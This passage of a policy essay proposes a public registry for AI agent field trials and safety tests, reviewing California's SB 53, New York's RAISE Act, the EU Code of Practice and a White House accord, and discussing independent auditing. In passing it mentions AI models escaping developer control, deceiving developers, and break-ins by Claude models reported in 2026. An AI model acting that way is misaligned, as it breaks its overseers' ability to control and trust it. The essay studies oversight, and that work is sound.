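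The hardest objection to answer is that companies would run fewer trials, or call them product tests to avoid registering them. To prevent relabelling, a registry could define a field trial as any use in which an agent handles outsiders' money, health or computer systems and the company measures the results, whatever the company calls it. Because software companies measure nearly everything, this definition would also cover almost every product on sale. Limiting it to trials with a planned end date would fix that, but a company could then avoid registration by never setting an end date.

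Buyers can help by treating any result from an unregistered trial as exploratory. A company that wants to advertise a trial's results would then have to register the trial before knowing whether it will succeed, so its failures would be in the registry too. This works for trials of how useful an agent is, but it does little for safety tests that the company never meant to advertise.

It is harder to predict whether companies would run fewer trials. Suppose a company runs ten trials a year and publishes four. If it reported every trial it registered, the public would see fewer results only if registration cut the number of trials below four. But the company also learns from trials it doesn't publish. If it ran six instead of ten, the public might know more about the agent, but the agent might be less safe. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted legal protection for good-faith safety research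 and auditing, which could give a company's lawyers less reason to advise against a trial. This objection has no complete answer, so it makes sense to start with a few important trials and watch how companies respond.

The last objection is that small firms can't afford the extra work. Writing a plan of a few pages costs little compared with running a trial, and Carro and colleagues say their protocol is particularly valuable for small and medium-sized teams, which may have no established way of running evaluations. An outside audit costs much more. The objection therefore applies only to auditing, and a free registry could accept small firms' plans without requiring an audit. Exempting small firms from registration would be a mistake, because even a start-up with 12 employees can harm a clinic's patients.

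### What current rules require

California, New York and the European Union have rules on AI safety reporting, and the White House has a voluntary accord with six companies. Neither the rules nor the accord requires a company to register a field trial in advance.

| Rule | Who receives the results | Does it cover field trials? | Does it cover null results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public, in summary | Only as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk | Yes, for those assessments |
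| New York's RAISE Act | The public, in summary | Only as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk | Yes, for those assessments |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Only as part of an assessment of systemic risk | Yes, if they are part of the risk analysis |
| White House Accord | A committee of the company's board | Not specifically | Not specifically |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and the results. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. Only certain types of incident count,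 such as an AI helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Developers have to summarise the results of these assessments whether or not they found a danger, so the law covers some null results. The framework is also a little like a preregistration, because it describes the thresholds a developer uses to decide whether a model is dangerous. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore raise a threshold after a worrying result and explain the change up to a month later.

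Most field trials fall outside the law because the harms they might reveal, such as a shopkeeping agent cheating its customers, don't threaten 50 lives. Developers also have to publish only when they "deploy" a model, which the law defines to exclude giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. If a clinic tried out an unreleased agent, the developer could argue that the clinic was helping to evaluate it, so no report was due.

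Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not have qualified, because the definition requires death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but these summaries are confidential. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

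New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amendment to it in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The act copies most of California's publication duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

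Two parts of the New York law could support registration. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company whose framework promised to register its safety tests would be legally bound to do so until it changed the framework. The law also creates an office that may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for "sharing plans and protocols". The law doesn't define that phrase, which may not have been meant to cover test plans. Still, of all these rules, this provision comes closest to a power to require registration.

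The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the EU's rules for the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to the public or the economy.

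Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Code also requires independent evaluators, unless the signatory's model is similarly safe to one that already complies or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

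The AI Office therefore sees more than the public does, but it would still need a list of tests made beforehand or access to the developer's records to notice that a test was missing.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

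The auditors' role is limited to assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). They could do that without asking whether the company had published its failed trials. They report to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes a duty to tell the public what the auditors find.

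The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before an auditor had checked anything.

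### What auditors could add

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who complained that it was hard to publish there, is the lead author of a much more ambitious proposal published in January 2026. He and his colleagues recommend that independent auditors verify companies' safety claims using confidential records, interviews with staff and access to the models. They argue that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld", and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

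The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which roughly matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and according to the proposal, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

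Without a registry, an auditor at the first level has to accept the company's answer about how many trials it ran. If the company had registered its trials as it went along, the auditor could compare the registry with the published reports in an afternoon, then check a few site visits, payments or server logs for unregistered trials. A company could still deceive the auditor, but it would have to hide a trial from the day the trial started, before knowing whether the results were unfavorable.

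Under the proposal, the board gets the full audit report, but the public may get only a summarised or redacted version. A company could then influence which findings the public sees, so selective reporting could recur when the audit is published. To reduce this risk, the auditor's contract could require every public version to state how many trials the company registered, how many it reported, and how many the auditor found outside the registry.

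Auditors also need some independence from the companies that pay them. Under the proposal, they would disclose financial relationships, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain business from the idea. That is a reason to check their estimate of how much auditing is needed, but the safeguards would apply to their employers too.

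### A staged design

The six companies in the accord could begin without a new law. They have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could include registration in the minimum standards due in January. A practical scheme might have three stages.

| Stage | What companies register | Public from the start | Sealed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First year | Field trials in which an agent handles outsiders' money, health or computer systems | Company, type of setting, dates and number of outcomes | Outcomes, thresholds, instructions and, if necessary, the partner's name |
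| 2. Second year | Safety tests and red-teaming of each new model | Company, type of risk, dates and planned hours or runs | Tasks, methods of attack and thresholds for alarm |
| 3. If voluntary reporting fails | The same trials and tests, by law | The same | The same, with copies held by a regulator |

Registration should start with field trials that involve outsiders, because failures in these trials can hurt people who never agreed to work for an AI company. These trials are also slow enough to plan, and they are hard to keep secret because partners and customers know about them. Safety tests are more numerous and need more secrecy, so the outside body should gain experience with field trials before it takes on safety tests.

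The company would send the full plan to the outside body before the trial starts. As in the shop trial, the report would be due 12 weeks after the planned end date, even if the trial ended early or never began. The plan would become public on the due date, or earlier if the report came out sooner.

The outside body could keep a dangerous detail sealed for longer, but it should publish the reason and review the decision every six months. California's law requires a developer that redacts a safety document to describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and to keep the original for five years. A registry could adopt the same rule for plans and reports.

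The main measure of success should be the share of registered trials that companies report on time:

on-time share = trials reported by their deadline ÷ all registered trials whose deadline has passed

A report should count only if it includes every registered outcome. Suppose 20 trials were due, and companies reported 15 on time, three late and two not at all. The on-time share is 75%, but leaving out the two unreported trials would raise it to 83%. The outside body should therefore calculate the figure itself and publish the counts with it each quarter.

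A company could score 100% by registering only the trials it expected to go well. To detect this, outsiders can collect a separate list of trials from partners' announcements, court papers and news reports, then check how many are in the registry. If eight of the ten trials they find are registered, the registry seems to cover about 80% of trials. With 20 trials in the registry, that suggests about 25 took place. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% estimate runs from about 44% to 97%. The estimate is also probably too high, because a company is more likely to register a trial that its partner has already announced than one that hasn't been made public.

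The companies should agree at the start on what would count as failure. For example, if the on-time share is still below 80% after two years, or outsiders keep finding trials that aren't in the registry, lawmakers should make registration compulsory. The law should define which trials it covers by facts in the public notice, such as the setting and the dates, to avoid the difficulty the FDA has had in working out which trials are covered.
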